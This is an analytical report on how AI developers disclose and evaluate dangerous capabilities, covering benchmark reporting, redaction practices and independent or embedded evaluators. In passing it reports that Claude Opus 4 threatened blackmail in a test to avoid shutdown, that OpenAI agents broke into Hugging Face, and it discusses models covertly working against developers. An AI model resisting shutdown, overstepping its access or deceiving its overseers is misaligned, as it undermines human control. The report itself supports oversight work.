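The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, measures how well a model solves problems in laboratory procedures. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks the single correct answer to each question. Both o3 and an earlier model, o1, scored 59%, so a reader of the report would probably conclude that o3 was no better at this kind of work.

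SecureBio recommends a harder format, in which the model must identify all the correct answers to a question. When SecureBio tested this format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so o3 answered about a quarter more questions correctly.

The easier format can hide a gain. Suppose one model recognises only the most obvious correct answer to each question, while another recognises all the correct answers. Both get the same score if one correct answer is enough, but only the second scores any points if they have to find every correct answer.

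The format is probably the main reason for the different results, but there could be others. OpenAI had used an early version of the test with slightly different questions, and SecureBio may have prompted the models differently.

OpenAI's report stated that the test was multiple choice with a single answer, and SecureBio published its recommendation only afterwards. The report did not explain how this format might affect the result, though OpenAI clearly explained why it changed the format of ProtocolQA. A reader who knew nothing about virology tests would have had no reason to suspect that the tie between o3 and o1 also needed an explanation.

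Google also used the easier format, while Anthropic used the harder one. Comparing the three companies' scores on "the virology test" therefore means comparing results from two different tests.

The problem even affects a comparison by Reed and colleagues. Google had compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added published scores from human experts and found that Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. This makes the model look much more capable than Google's chart did. However, as Reed and colleagues note below their chart, the experts had taken the virology test in the harder format, so that part of the comparison is unfair to the experts.

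### Missing information in a database of scores

Reed and colleagues examined three documents closely. In June 2026, Ghosh and colleagues applied their Evaluation Cards software to a public database of about 102,000 results, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Some of their main figures, which look alarming, do not measure what a reader would expect.

The software measures how completely the database describes each benchmark by checking for 28 pieces of information, including the benchmark's purpose, scoring rules and known limitations. The median benchmark had three of the 28 (10.7%).

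Much of this information comes from a separate tool that uses a language model to describe benchmarks from published papers and online repositories. The database had these descriptions for 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Among the benchmarks with results for GPT-5, those with a description were 93% complete and the rest were 11% complete. If other benchmarks follow the same pattern, the two-thirds without a description would put the median at about three items, however complete the others are. The 10.7% figure therefore probably reflects how many benchmarks the tool has covered. It is weak evidence of how much benchmark designers have published, and even weaker evidence of how well AI developers report their tests.

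The database contained 49,865 combinations of a model and a benchmark, and for 98.2% of them only one party had reported a result. That party is usually someone other than the developer. The share of combinations with results from the developer alone was highest for benchmarks that test AI agents, at 15.1%, and was 0.8% for safety benchmarks. The safety figure may understate how often only developers test for safety, because the database contains only results that somebody contributed or that software collected from public sources. Developers' private tests for dangerous abilities may be missing from it.

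The 98.2% figure does show that readers rarely have a second score to compare with the first. In 181 cases, more than one organisation had reported the same measure for the same model and benchmark, and in 94 of these (52%) the scores differed by more than the software's threshold of 5%. GPT-5's scores on MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, ranged from 84.7% to 98.9% across three organisations.

Some of these disagreements may be harmless. The same threshold applies to short and long benchmarks, although chance affects scores on short ones more. One organisation gave Llama 3.2 a score of 20.9% on a benchmark and another gave it 61.8%, but Llama 3.2 is a family of models of very different sizes, so the two organisations may not have tested the same one.

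A reader needs the settings to find out why two scores differ. The software checks for two basic settings, the temperature (which controls randomness) and the maximum length of an answer. For AI agents, it also checks for an evaluation plan and the limits on the agent. Of the results it examined, 96.5% lacked at least one required item.

Developers and third parties had both reported results for 180 combinations of model and benchmark. On average, third parties' entries for these combinations included 16.6% of the basic settings, while developers' entries included none. Comparing the same models on the same benchmarks rules out the explanation that third parties chose tests that were easier to document.

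Even so, the database may exaggerate the gap. Some of its results come directly from evaluation programs that can record settings automatically, and third parties may be more likely to supply results this way. A developer might also have stated the temperature in a model report without anyone copying it into the database. A blank field in a chemical summary is ambiguous in the same way. Looking up the 180 results in the developers' own documents could resolve the ambiguity in the database, and should take a few days at most.

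### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclosed about their main AI models, giving one point for each of 100 kinds of information. Most of these concern subjects other than testing, such as training data, energy use and customers, so a company's total is a poor guide to how well it reports its tests, and the individual items are more useful.

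| Information disclosed | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests, published with the model | 12 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the capability tests | 2 |
| How far the training data overlapped with the test questions | 0 |
| Results of risk tests, published with the model | 4 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | 1 |
| Names of outside organisations hired to test for risks | 5 |
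| Results of tests of the model's safeguards | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the safeguard tests | 0 |

Companies were much more willing to publish results than the means of checking them. They were also three times as likely to report on capabilities as on risks. Wan and colleagues suggest that good capability scores help to sell a model, while bad risk results could expose the company to lawsuits. That seems likely, but it can't be tested with the index. The item on risk tests also requires companies to publish their results when they release the model, so a thorough but late report would earn no point.

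The item on overlap concerns contamination, which occurs when test data also appears in the training data. No company disclosed this overlap adequately. That is particularly unfortunate because usually only the developer has the complete training data, so outsiders cannot measure the overlap properly.

IBM was the only company to publish code and prompts for its risk tests, and it had the highest total on the index, at 95 points. AI21 Labs and Writer, which also sell mainly to businesses, came next. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and four others averaged 36. IBM's score shows that a company can disclose nearly everything the index covers. The index awards points for disclosure, not test quality, so the score doesn't show that IBM's tests were better than anyone else's.

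The average total fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, which Wan and colleagues describe as a decline in transparency, but the two figures are hard to compare because both the items and the group of companies changed. Of the 100 items in 2025, 55 were new and only nine were unchanged, and the researchers had deliberately made several of the others stricter. In 2024, 14 companies prepared their own reports for the index, while in 2025 only seven did and the researchers had to search for information about the other six.

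Some of the decline was real. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but it did not do so in 2025. An average over the nine unchanged items would give a fairer comparison, but it would cover very little.

The scoring was fairly consistent. Two people separately scored each company on each item and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then correct or add to the information, which raised their scores by nearly ten points on average. A low score may therefore reflect unwillingness to spend time on the index as well as secrecy. Ten other companies didn't take part, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple, which declined.

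The index and the STREAM comparison are not completely independent, because Rishi Bommasani worked on both the index and STREAM. The index covered ten more companies and used a different list of questions, yet it also found that developers report scores more readily than methods.

### Reports since mid-2025

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, listed what eight developers disclosed about tests on models current in late 2025. The list covers four areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, and deception or other misaligned behaviour. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported tests in all four areas, while DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba reported none in any.

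Meta and xAI were in between. Meta's report on Llama 4 mentioned tests of whether the model could help someone attack with chemical or biological weapons, but gave no results or details of the method. xAI used one page to report Grok 4's scores on four biological and chemical benchmarks, while Anthropic used 12 pages to describe its biological tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Length is a crude measure of quality, but it would be difficult to meet most of STREAM's criteria for four benchmarks on a single page.

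The inventory lists what each report covers but doesn't score how well. It includes a few details that matter to an assessor. Google disclosed that it left out two tests of automated AI research because of security concerns about internet access. Google also put the methods for its deception tests in a separate research paper, and STREAM would not normally give credit for details outside the model report.

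The most recent grades come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July.

| Company | Information sharing | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | B− | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | B− | C+ |
| Meta | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | D | D− |
| Z.ai | D | F |
| Alibaba | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D− | F |
| Mistral | D− | F |

No company received a higher grade for risk assessment than for information sharing. The companies may be better at publishing what they do than at testing for risks, but the two grades are based on different questions, so the reviewers may have set a higher standard for risk assessment.

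These grades are too broad to replace scoring the model reports. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), seven outside reviewers graded the companies on 37 indicators, mostly from public material. Only ten of the indicators concern information sharing. The institute also sent the companies a survey, which Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer. The institute's campaigning gives it an interest in the result. However, the ranking of the companies is similar to the pattern in its inventory, which readers can check against the published reports.

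None of this shows whether 2026 model reports would do better under STREAM than those from spring 2025. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed but had not measured this. Releases have also become harder to document. When OpenAI updated ChatGPT on 6 August 2026, it introduced a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol and kept an earlier one in Codex, its coding tool. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) distinguishes them by month of release. Without the month, a reader couldn't tell which version a score for "GPT-5.6 Sol" belonged to.

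Repeating the STREAM comparison with 2026 reports from the same three companies would show whether their reporting has improved. At least one scorer should have had no part in writing the standard.

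## Reporting what cannot be published

Some gaps in a report are deliberate and reasonable. An AI developer may leave out a test question about biological weapons because it could help someone build such a weapon, and a drug company removes patients' names from a trial report. Readers still have to judge the test, so the report must offer a substitute for the missing material. The best substitute depends on why the material was withheld.

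| Reason | Example | What the assessor loses | What can stand in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secret | A chemical's exact composition, or the data used to fine-tune a model for a test | Whether the sample matches the product, or how well the testers drew out the model's ability | A range instead of an exact figure, or the hours of work spent |
| Personal data | A trial patient's age, country and medical history | Details that might explain a side effect | An anonymised account that keeps the event and its timing |
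| Hazardous detail | The name of a pathogen, or a way round a model's safeguards | Whether the test resembles the real threat | A sample with the dangerous words blacked out, and a statement from an expert who read all of it |
| Questions that lose their value once public | A private benchmark and its answer key | Whether the answers are right | The number and type of questions, one sample, and an outside check of the answer key |

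Some reasons for withholding information expire. A developer can publish a private benchmark after it stops using it, but instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen may never be safe to publish. In medicine, if a trial is still running and its participants don't know who is getting the drug, early results could influence the rest of the trial. The European Medicines Agency has guidance on temporarily blacking out such results, according to its *Summary of changes to the External guidance*. An author who gives a reason for each omission can often also say when the missing information should become publishable.

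### Confidentiality under REACH

Under Article 118 of REACH, ECHA normally keeps some details secret, such as the exact tonnage a company produces. Under Article 119, it always publishes others, including the result of each toxicity study. It also publishes study summaries unless it accepts a company's reason for keeping them secret. A company can therefore ask ECHA to publish a result without the summary that would let an outsider assess it.

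Software filters each registration before it reaches ECHA's website, and in 2015 the software removed more information than companies had asked to withhold. According to *Transparency of chemical risk assessment data under REACH*, it removed some explanations only because their fields might contain confidential information. It also hid a study's title and author if the registrant had entered the testing laboratory or the report number, so filling in more of the form could reduce what was published.

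ECHA's staff redact chemical safety reports by hand, which is slower but more precise. The five reports that the researchers requested arrived after 57 working days. ECHA blacked out details of unpublished studies, such as their authors, in all five reports, the substance's composition in four, and the discussion of some study results in one. In two reports, it also removed the exact tonnage and figures that would reveal it, such as the ratio of expected exposure to the safe level. Calculating that ratio is the last step of a safety assessment. A statement that every ratio was below 1 would have shown that expected exposure was below the safe level without revealing the tonnage.

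### Redacted clinical reports

Under Policy 0070, EMA publishes the clinical study reports that drug companies submit when they apply to sell a medicine throughout the EU. EMA assumes that clinical data are generally not commercially confidential, so the company has to justify each exception. It must give specific reasons and should redact particular words, figures or sections instead of whole pages, according to LexBlog. Readers can see each redaction and its type, because a black box labelled "CCI" covers commercial information and a light blue one labelled "PPD" covers personal data, according to EMA's *Clinical data publication*.

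In the first year, from October 2016, EMA published about 1.3 million pages from 54 applications. Companies proposed commercial redactions in 28 of them, and EMA accepted 24% of those redactions, which left 134 pages with any commercial information blacked out. The refusals suggest that companies will try to redact too much if nobody reviews their claims, although the companies were new to the policy and may have misunderstood it.

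Those figures don't include personal data, which are harder to deal with because removing a name may not be enough. In a trial of 30 people with a rare disease at one hospital, an age and a date could identify someone. *Showcasing EMA's Clinical Data Publication and use by researchers* (Henry-Eude, 2025) lists what EMA considers when judging this risk, including how common the disease is and how many patients, hospitals and countries took part.

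Suppose a report describes a 43-year-old Danish woman who had a stroke on 6 May 2021, 12 days after her first dose of a drug. The public version could describe a woman in her forties who had a stroke 12 days after her first dose. An assessor could still consider whether the drug caused the stroke, but couldn't match her to a hospital record. Under EMA's *Clinical Data Publication (CDP) Questions and Answers (Q&As)* (2025), companies may not remove such accounts by default. If they have to black out a whole account to protect a patient, they must explain why in an anonymisation report, which EMA also publishes. EMA comments on the company's method but doesn't formally endorse it.

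The published reports are better for appraising a trial than for recomputing its results. Companies may remove the lists of individual patients' abnormal laboratory values. EMA publishes a sample of the form that staff used to record each patient's data, but not the completed forms. The team that re-analysed Study 329 needed completed forms to reclassify side effects.

Publication also depends on EMA having enough staff. The agency suspended the policy in 2018 to keep its other work going, according to Pink Sheet's *EMA Looks For Efficiencies For Companies Ahead Of Relaunching Clinical Data Transparency*, though it later published data on COVID-19 medicines. When the policy restarted, it first covered medicines with new active substances if EMA's expert committee had decided on their applications in September 2023 or later. Since May 2025 it has also covered other new medicines, new versions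 of existing ones and new uses for them. It excludes generics, biosimilars (close copies of biological medicines) and hybrids, whose applications rely partly on an existing medicine's data.

### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

No agency reviews AI developers' redactions. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body for AI developers, and its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sets out what members think they should share about biological tests.

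| Tier | Who receives it | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Everyone | The research question, broad methods, a sample question, the models tested, the main findings and the study's limitations |
| Trusted networks | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers and key suppliers | Full threat models, detailed methods, detailed interpretation, and the tools or fine-tuning used to improve the model's performance |
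| Private | The developer and, where they need it, evaluators or national security bodies | Specific weaknesses in a model, training data and private test questions |

Under the Forum's precautionary tiers, developers should share information more widely only if they are highly confident that it won't help an attacker or draw attention to a dangerous idea. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to publish, whereas EMA puts it on the company that wants to withhold something. The Forum's approach is easier to defend for a pathogen than for a sales figure, because nobody can take back a published protocol. But the developer applies the rule to its own results, and it may also have commercial reasons to withhold them.

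The right tier can depend on the result. The Forum recommends naming the models tested, unless the model isn't public yet and the test found a weakness that could seriously increase biological risks. If a model has crossed a danger threshold, a developer may publish little more than the overall risk level. Some experts want more openness when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability. This makes sense, because a developer has much more to gain from understating its model's danger than from exaggerating it.

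Many of the Forum's experts wanted developers to publish their elicitation methods, but others feared that this would show attackers how to get more capability out of a model. The Forum suggests publishing the hours spent on elicitation and general principles, such as whether the model had tools. The hours alone are a weak substitute for the detail that STREAM requires for full credit.

### STREAM's third-party statements

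Under the tiers, the public learns nothing about what the trusted readers thought. STREAM addresses this by letting a developer withhold sensitive information without losing credit if the model report confirms that an independent party received that specific information and the party supplies an attestation about it. McCaslin and colleagues suggest a government AI safety or security institute for this role. The rule covers proprietary methods as well as security risks, and developers may use it for any detail they reasonably believe it would be against the public interest to publish.

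A reader who relies on an attestation is trusting someone else instead of the developer, so an attestation isn't a full substitute for evidence. Its value depends on what it contains, and the rule requires only that it be relevant to the withheld information.

In this invented example, a developer tests Model N on a private benchmark about growing a dangerous virus. It can't publish the questions because they are hazardous and would lose their value as a test once public. The model report contains the entry below.

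| Item | Public entry |
|---|---|
| Test | 80 private questions on finding out why an experiment with a dangerous virus failed. Model N answered all of them. |
| Sample question | "A laboratory growing [virus] finds that [measurement] fell by half after [step, 12 words]. Give the most likely cause and a way to confirm it." |
| Sample answer | [Cause, 15 words] [Test, 40 words]. The question is of average difficulty and typical of the benchmark. |
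| Scoring | One mark for an answer with both the right cause and a workable test. Another AI model graded the answers against an answer key by three virologists. |
| Result | 36 of 80, or 45% (95% interval 34% to 56%). Before the test, we decided to rule out the ability if the whole interval was below 60%, the average score of ten other virologists. |
| Withheld | The other 79 questions, the answer key and Model N's answers (hazardous). We will review this decision in two years. |

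Readers can still see from the blacked-out question that Model N had to diagnose a fault and propose a test, which is harder than recalling a fact. The word counts show how much is missing. McCaslin and colleagues also give word counts for redacted text in a sample answer, where four missing steps take up about 600 words.

On this evidence alone, the developer seems right to rule out the ability. But a reader can't check the answer key or the grading, so the attestation matters. The table compares an informative attestation with an empty one.

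| What the reader needs to know | Informative attestation | Empty attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Who looked | Two named virologists from a government institute that takes no money from the developer | "Independent experts" |
| What they saw | All 80 questions, the answer key, and 20 of Model N's answers, which they picked at random | "Our evaluation materials" |
| For how long | Five working days, three weeks before release | Nothing |
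| What the developer refused | The prompts it had tried and dropped, which it called a trade secret | Nothing |
| What they concluded | The questions fit the threat and the answer key is sound, but the automated grader marked three correct answers out of 20 as wrong | "The process was rigorous" |
| Whether they could publish freely | The developer could remove hazardous details but not change the conclusions. It removed one virus's name | Nothing |

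With the informative version, an outsider can overturn the developer's conclusion without seeing a complete question. If the grader made the same mistake throughout, about 12 of the 80 answers deserved a mark they didn't get, and the true score would be 48 out of 80, or exactly 60%. A sample of 20 is small, so the number of wrongly marked answers could be from about 3 to 30. Regrading all 80 would settle the question.

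Because of the refusal to share the dropped prompts, the virologists couldn't tell whether the developer had found a better way to question Model N and then not used it. Readers therefore can't know how good the elicitation was, even though the virologists approved of the questions.

The empty version could describe the same review, but it could also describe a half-hour video call with a consultant who hopes for another contract, so it should hardly change a reader's view. A company that wrote the benchmark would also be a poor choice of reviewer, because it has an interest in defending its own questions. Suitable reviewers may be scarce. Under the Forum's tiers, private test questions should normally go only to developers, evaluators and national security bodies, so a university virologist would need an exception.

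Even a good attestation covers only what the reviewers saw. The two virologists did not run Model N themselves or check the developer's other tests, both of which a full outside review might include.

### When secrecy hides a bad result

The main objection to all these arrangements is that a company can use a good reason for secrecy to hide an embarrassing result. A developer whose safeguards failed badly could class the failure as a vulnerability and keep it private. The Forum's answer is a time limit, under which developers may share such a weakness more widely once they have fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months. The limit only works if outsiders know that something is due for release, so the developer should at least publish the date.

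Requiring a reason for each gap makes it harder to hide a bad result, because someone can challenge the reason. A developer can plausibly call a virus's name hazardous, but not the number of questions or the average score. EMA's record suggests that such challenges work when the reviewer has the power to refuse a redaction. If a company goes to court over a refusal, EMA publishes the report with the disputed parts blacked out until the court rules on the company's request for temporary protection. But EMA doesn't publish its conclusions on proposed redactions, so outsiders can't judge the ones it accepts. Since 2016, ECHA's website has shown which information it removed after accepting a confidentiality claim, but the researchers who studied the site wanted ECHA to publish the company's reason and its own decision as well.

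Marking each redaction shows readers where text is missing and how much, but it doesn't prevent excessive redaction. Citeline's *Sponsors Under Fire For Excessive Data Redactions & Deferrals In EU Clinical Trials Portal* reports that the EU's separate register of clinical trials contains completely blacked-out pages. It also reports concern that national authorities rarely object.

A public version history shows readers what has been removed from a report since publication. When two solubility figures vanished from the public summaries for Pigment Violet 29, outsiders could prove it only because a US agency had kept a copy. An AI developer could avoid such disputes by keeping every version of a model report online with a dated list of changes. If it had to remove hazardous information it had published by mistake, it could mark the gap in the old version and give the reason.

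These measures don't reveal a test that the developer never mentions, because the report has no gap to mark. EMA reduces this risk by sending the company a list of the documents it expects to publish, drawn from an application that its own experts have read. The policy applies even if EMA rejects the medicine or the company withdraws its application, so a company can't hide bad trials by withdrawing. An AI developer could give its outside reviewers a complete list of the tests it ran on a model, and the attestation could then cover whether the report includes them all.

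## Outside checks when the developer is the evaluator

A model report that meets every STREAM criterion can still mislead, because the developer chose the tests, ran them and interpreted the scores. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) describes a workshop where Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, criticised a system in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

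### What a complete report cannot fix

Suppose a developer will treat a model as safe if it scores below 50% on a test of 100 questions, and the model can answer 55% of such questions on average. The model will score below 50% by luck about 13% of the time. If the developer tries five different sets of 100 questions and reports only the lowest score, the chance that the reported score is below 50% rises to about 51% (1 − 0.866⁵).

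Selection can also make a model look worse than it is. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a test in which Claude Opus 4 threatened to blackmail a fictional user who planned to shut it down. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, the researchers had set out to produce blackmail and tried repeatedly, which most press coverage failed to stress. The same year, the UK's AI Security Institute complained that many such tests lack hypotheses and control conditions.

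The remedy for both is to register the tests and thresholds before running anything, as drug companies register clinical trials. A developer whose plan contains dangerous questions can instead publish a hash, a short string of characters that a program computes from the plan's file. Changing one word of the plan would change the hash, so a reviewer who later receives the plan can recompute the hash and confirm that the plan hasn't changed. The developer would also have to list every plan it registered, or it could register five and reveal only one.

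Reviewers also need the full list of runs from the evaluation record, because a developer can register a test and then quietly drop it. NIST already makes similar suggestions in its voluntary risk framework, such as recording the metrics a developer considered but didn't use and justifying any decision not to measure a risk (Winters and Fergusson, 2023, *Framing the Risk Management Framework*).

A threshold is harder to fix in advance. Registering it would achieve very little if the wording is vague, because the developer could reinterpret it without rewriting it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses the documents in which twelve developers set out how they will manage severe risks. A company that adopted the best practice of all its peers would score 54% in this assessment, three times the median. The paper concludes that the developers' commitments are often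 too vague for an outsider to determine whether a company has kept them.

Registration does little to prevent weak elicitation either, since a team can register a poor set-up and then follow it. One remedy is to separate the team that tests a model from the team that decides on its release. Testers who aren't responsible for the launch date have less reason to stop looking for a better prompt, but they still work for the company, like the staff of a GLP quality assurance unit. An outsider also needs to know who can overrule the testers, and the Future of Life Institute found that even the fuller safety frameworks sometimes leave unclear who has the authority to decide.

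The last problem is that possibly no one outside the developer has compared the report with the evaluation record. A spot check can be fairly small. If 10 of 200 reported results don't match the logs, a reviewer who checks 20 at random has about a 66% chance of finding at least one mismatch. If only one result is wrong, the chance is 10%. The reviewer has to choose the 20, because a developer that wanted to hide a bad entry could leave it out of the sample.

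### From the public report to a rerun

The shallowest outside review is reading the developer's public report, as Reed and colleagues did when they scored three such reports against STREAM. Reviewers need no permission and can publish what they like, but they can't see what the developer wrote in private.

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 shows why that matters. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company's threshold is the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In the public version of the report, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that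 the true figure could plausibly be above two.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, read the private version and calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

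The public sentence accurately described Anthropic's central estimate. But it left out the fact readers most needed, that the estimate was too close to the line for anyone to be sure which side the company was on. Readers could not have learned this from the public version, however carefully they read it. Anthropic could redact non-public information from METR's review, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended on the redacted material.

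Reviewers can't check some facts even when they have a private report. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it gave OpenAI a checklist of statements about the model and its training that METR's conclusions depended on, and OpenAI answered them. Such assurances show readers which parts of the argument depend on the company's word, though they don't verify those parts. They also make it harder for a company that answers a specific question falsely to claim later that it misunderstood. METR took no fee for the GPT-5 evaluation, but it disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report before publication.

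A reviewer who reruns a developer's test gets their own results. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) lists confirming a developer's claims and adding independent methods among the purposes of outside assessment. Checking the claims can catch errors and false reporting. But a reviewer who faithfully repeats a test that elicited the model's abilities poorly will get the same misleading score, so only independent methods are much use against weak elicitation.

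SecureBio, which created the Virology Capabilities Test, runs its own biology tests on models before their release, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It keeps some questions entirely private, and a much better score on the rest of the questions would suggest contamination. Some companies cover the cost of the work and others pay nothing, and SecureBio discloses which. It writes its own public reports, after letting the developer identify confidential business information. It gives only summary scores so that developers can't train their models to do well on particular questions, but this also prevents outsiders from recomputing its results.

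The main difficulty with outside evaluation has been time. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with its Astra model before release. SecureBio, which had already reduced the scope of its assessment, got four. AEF-1, the standard it follows, states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that outsiders often get 10 to 14 days' notice. If a model does badly in four days of testing, a reader can't easily tell whether it lacks the ability or the testers ran out of time.

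### Working inside the company

Even a long test of a finished model can come too late. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing the final model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo also points out that many risks depend on a company's procedures as well as on the model.

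METR reviewed Anthropic's private report as part of a much deeper investigation. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR examined data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff, between 12 August and 29 October. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI. Anthropic's staff had estimated in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR treated those estimates as very weak evidence.

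METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Its researchers disagreed about how to interpret some of the data.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to speed up. That is a reasonable justification for withholding a training method, but outsiders can't tell whether it applies to everything Anthropic removed, because no independent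 body ruled on the redactions. The European Medicines Agency does this for drug companies.

The main dispute is over what the findings mean for Anthropic's own threshold. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described the report as her colleagues' work, thought Anthropic had already crossed its line for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis. Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time, and investors may have found a doubled rate of progress attractive. The finding may therefore have suited the company even if it was unwelcome to a safety team, so METR's willingness to publish it is only moderate evidence of METR's independence.

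McCandlish also said that METR's work was separate from the "embedded" evaluators that Anthropic had promised in September 2026. These would be outsiders who work inside the company with much the same access as employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise.

In mid-September, Anthropic announced the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded partner. Accenture also has a business arrangement with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to companies. NPR found that the two companies' press releases did not address the possible conflict of interest. Accenture referred NPR to those press releases, and Anthropic did not reply.

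OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on 16 November. The table draws on the assessors' announcements and on ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with scoped access |
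| Goodfire | Models during training, to find faults | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but Goodfire will also publish findings |
| METR | Alignment (whether models do what their developers intend) and monitoring | Two assessments, focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | What OpenAI's own alignment tests miss | Six weeks on site |

Transluce's task comes closest to checking a developer's own evaluations. Its staff will review the scope and quality of OpenAI's tests and report to the public as well as to OpenAI, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research stresses its right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. That right matters because readers who don't know what a reviewer couldn't see may take silence for approval. Both pilots were too new to have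 finished by early December.

Critics think the programme falls short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen access over time.

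In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that OpenAI has not met the pledge. He notes that OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the White House accord without mentioning Altman's earlier and stronger promise. The critics are right about the pledge, because an employee who needed approval for every new contact would have trouble doing the job. But the assessors can get source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, which is far more than SecureBio had for Astra.

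Two proposals from September give a standard of comparison. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators to have the same access as senior staff who do comparable risk assessments, private conversations with relevant employees, and protection from retaliation. It would allow redactions only for a limited time. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear way to escalate serious concerns. A six-week pilot can't provide continuous assessment, but it may be a sensible way to start.

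### What AEF-1 requires

The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of outside evaluators that Transluce founded and chairs. Transluce's *Governance* dates the forum's standard, *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, to 4 December 2025. AEF-1 comes with a checklist, which SecureBio helped to write. SecureBio also describes how it applies each of the five main items.

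| Item | How SecureBio applies it | What a reader still has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient access and resources | It requests a version close to the public one and another without safety filters, discloses what it received, and reports if this was too little | That the versions supplied are what the developer claims |
| Conflicts of interest | It accepts no payment that depends on the results, lets no developer control its work, and discloses funding and other conflicts | That the evaluator has recognised every relevant tie |
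| Analytic autonomy | It chooses the methods and controls the analysis and wording | That the wish for future work hasn't softened the wording |
| Transparent methods and results | It publishes the tests, tools, settings, scores, model versions and period of access | That the private questions are good ones |
| Sensitive information | It withholds hazardous details and protected intellectual property but not unfavourable results, and states whether the gaps affect its conclusions materially | Its judgement of what is material |

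The item on access led to the disclosure about Astra, though it can't make a company provide more time. Without that disclosure, readers would probably have assumed that SecureBio had enough time for its assessment.

The rules on conflicts of interest have attracted the most criticism. Section 2.2 prohibits the company under test from controlling the evaluator organisationally or financially. Section 2.4 requires disclosure of potential conflicts, and the checklist includes a question on whether any evaluation staff also work for that company or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that this question misses people who have just left the company or are about to join it. The journal *PNAS*, by contrast, counts interests from the previous 48 months.

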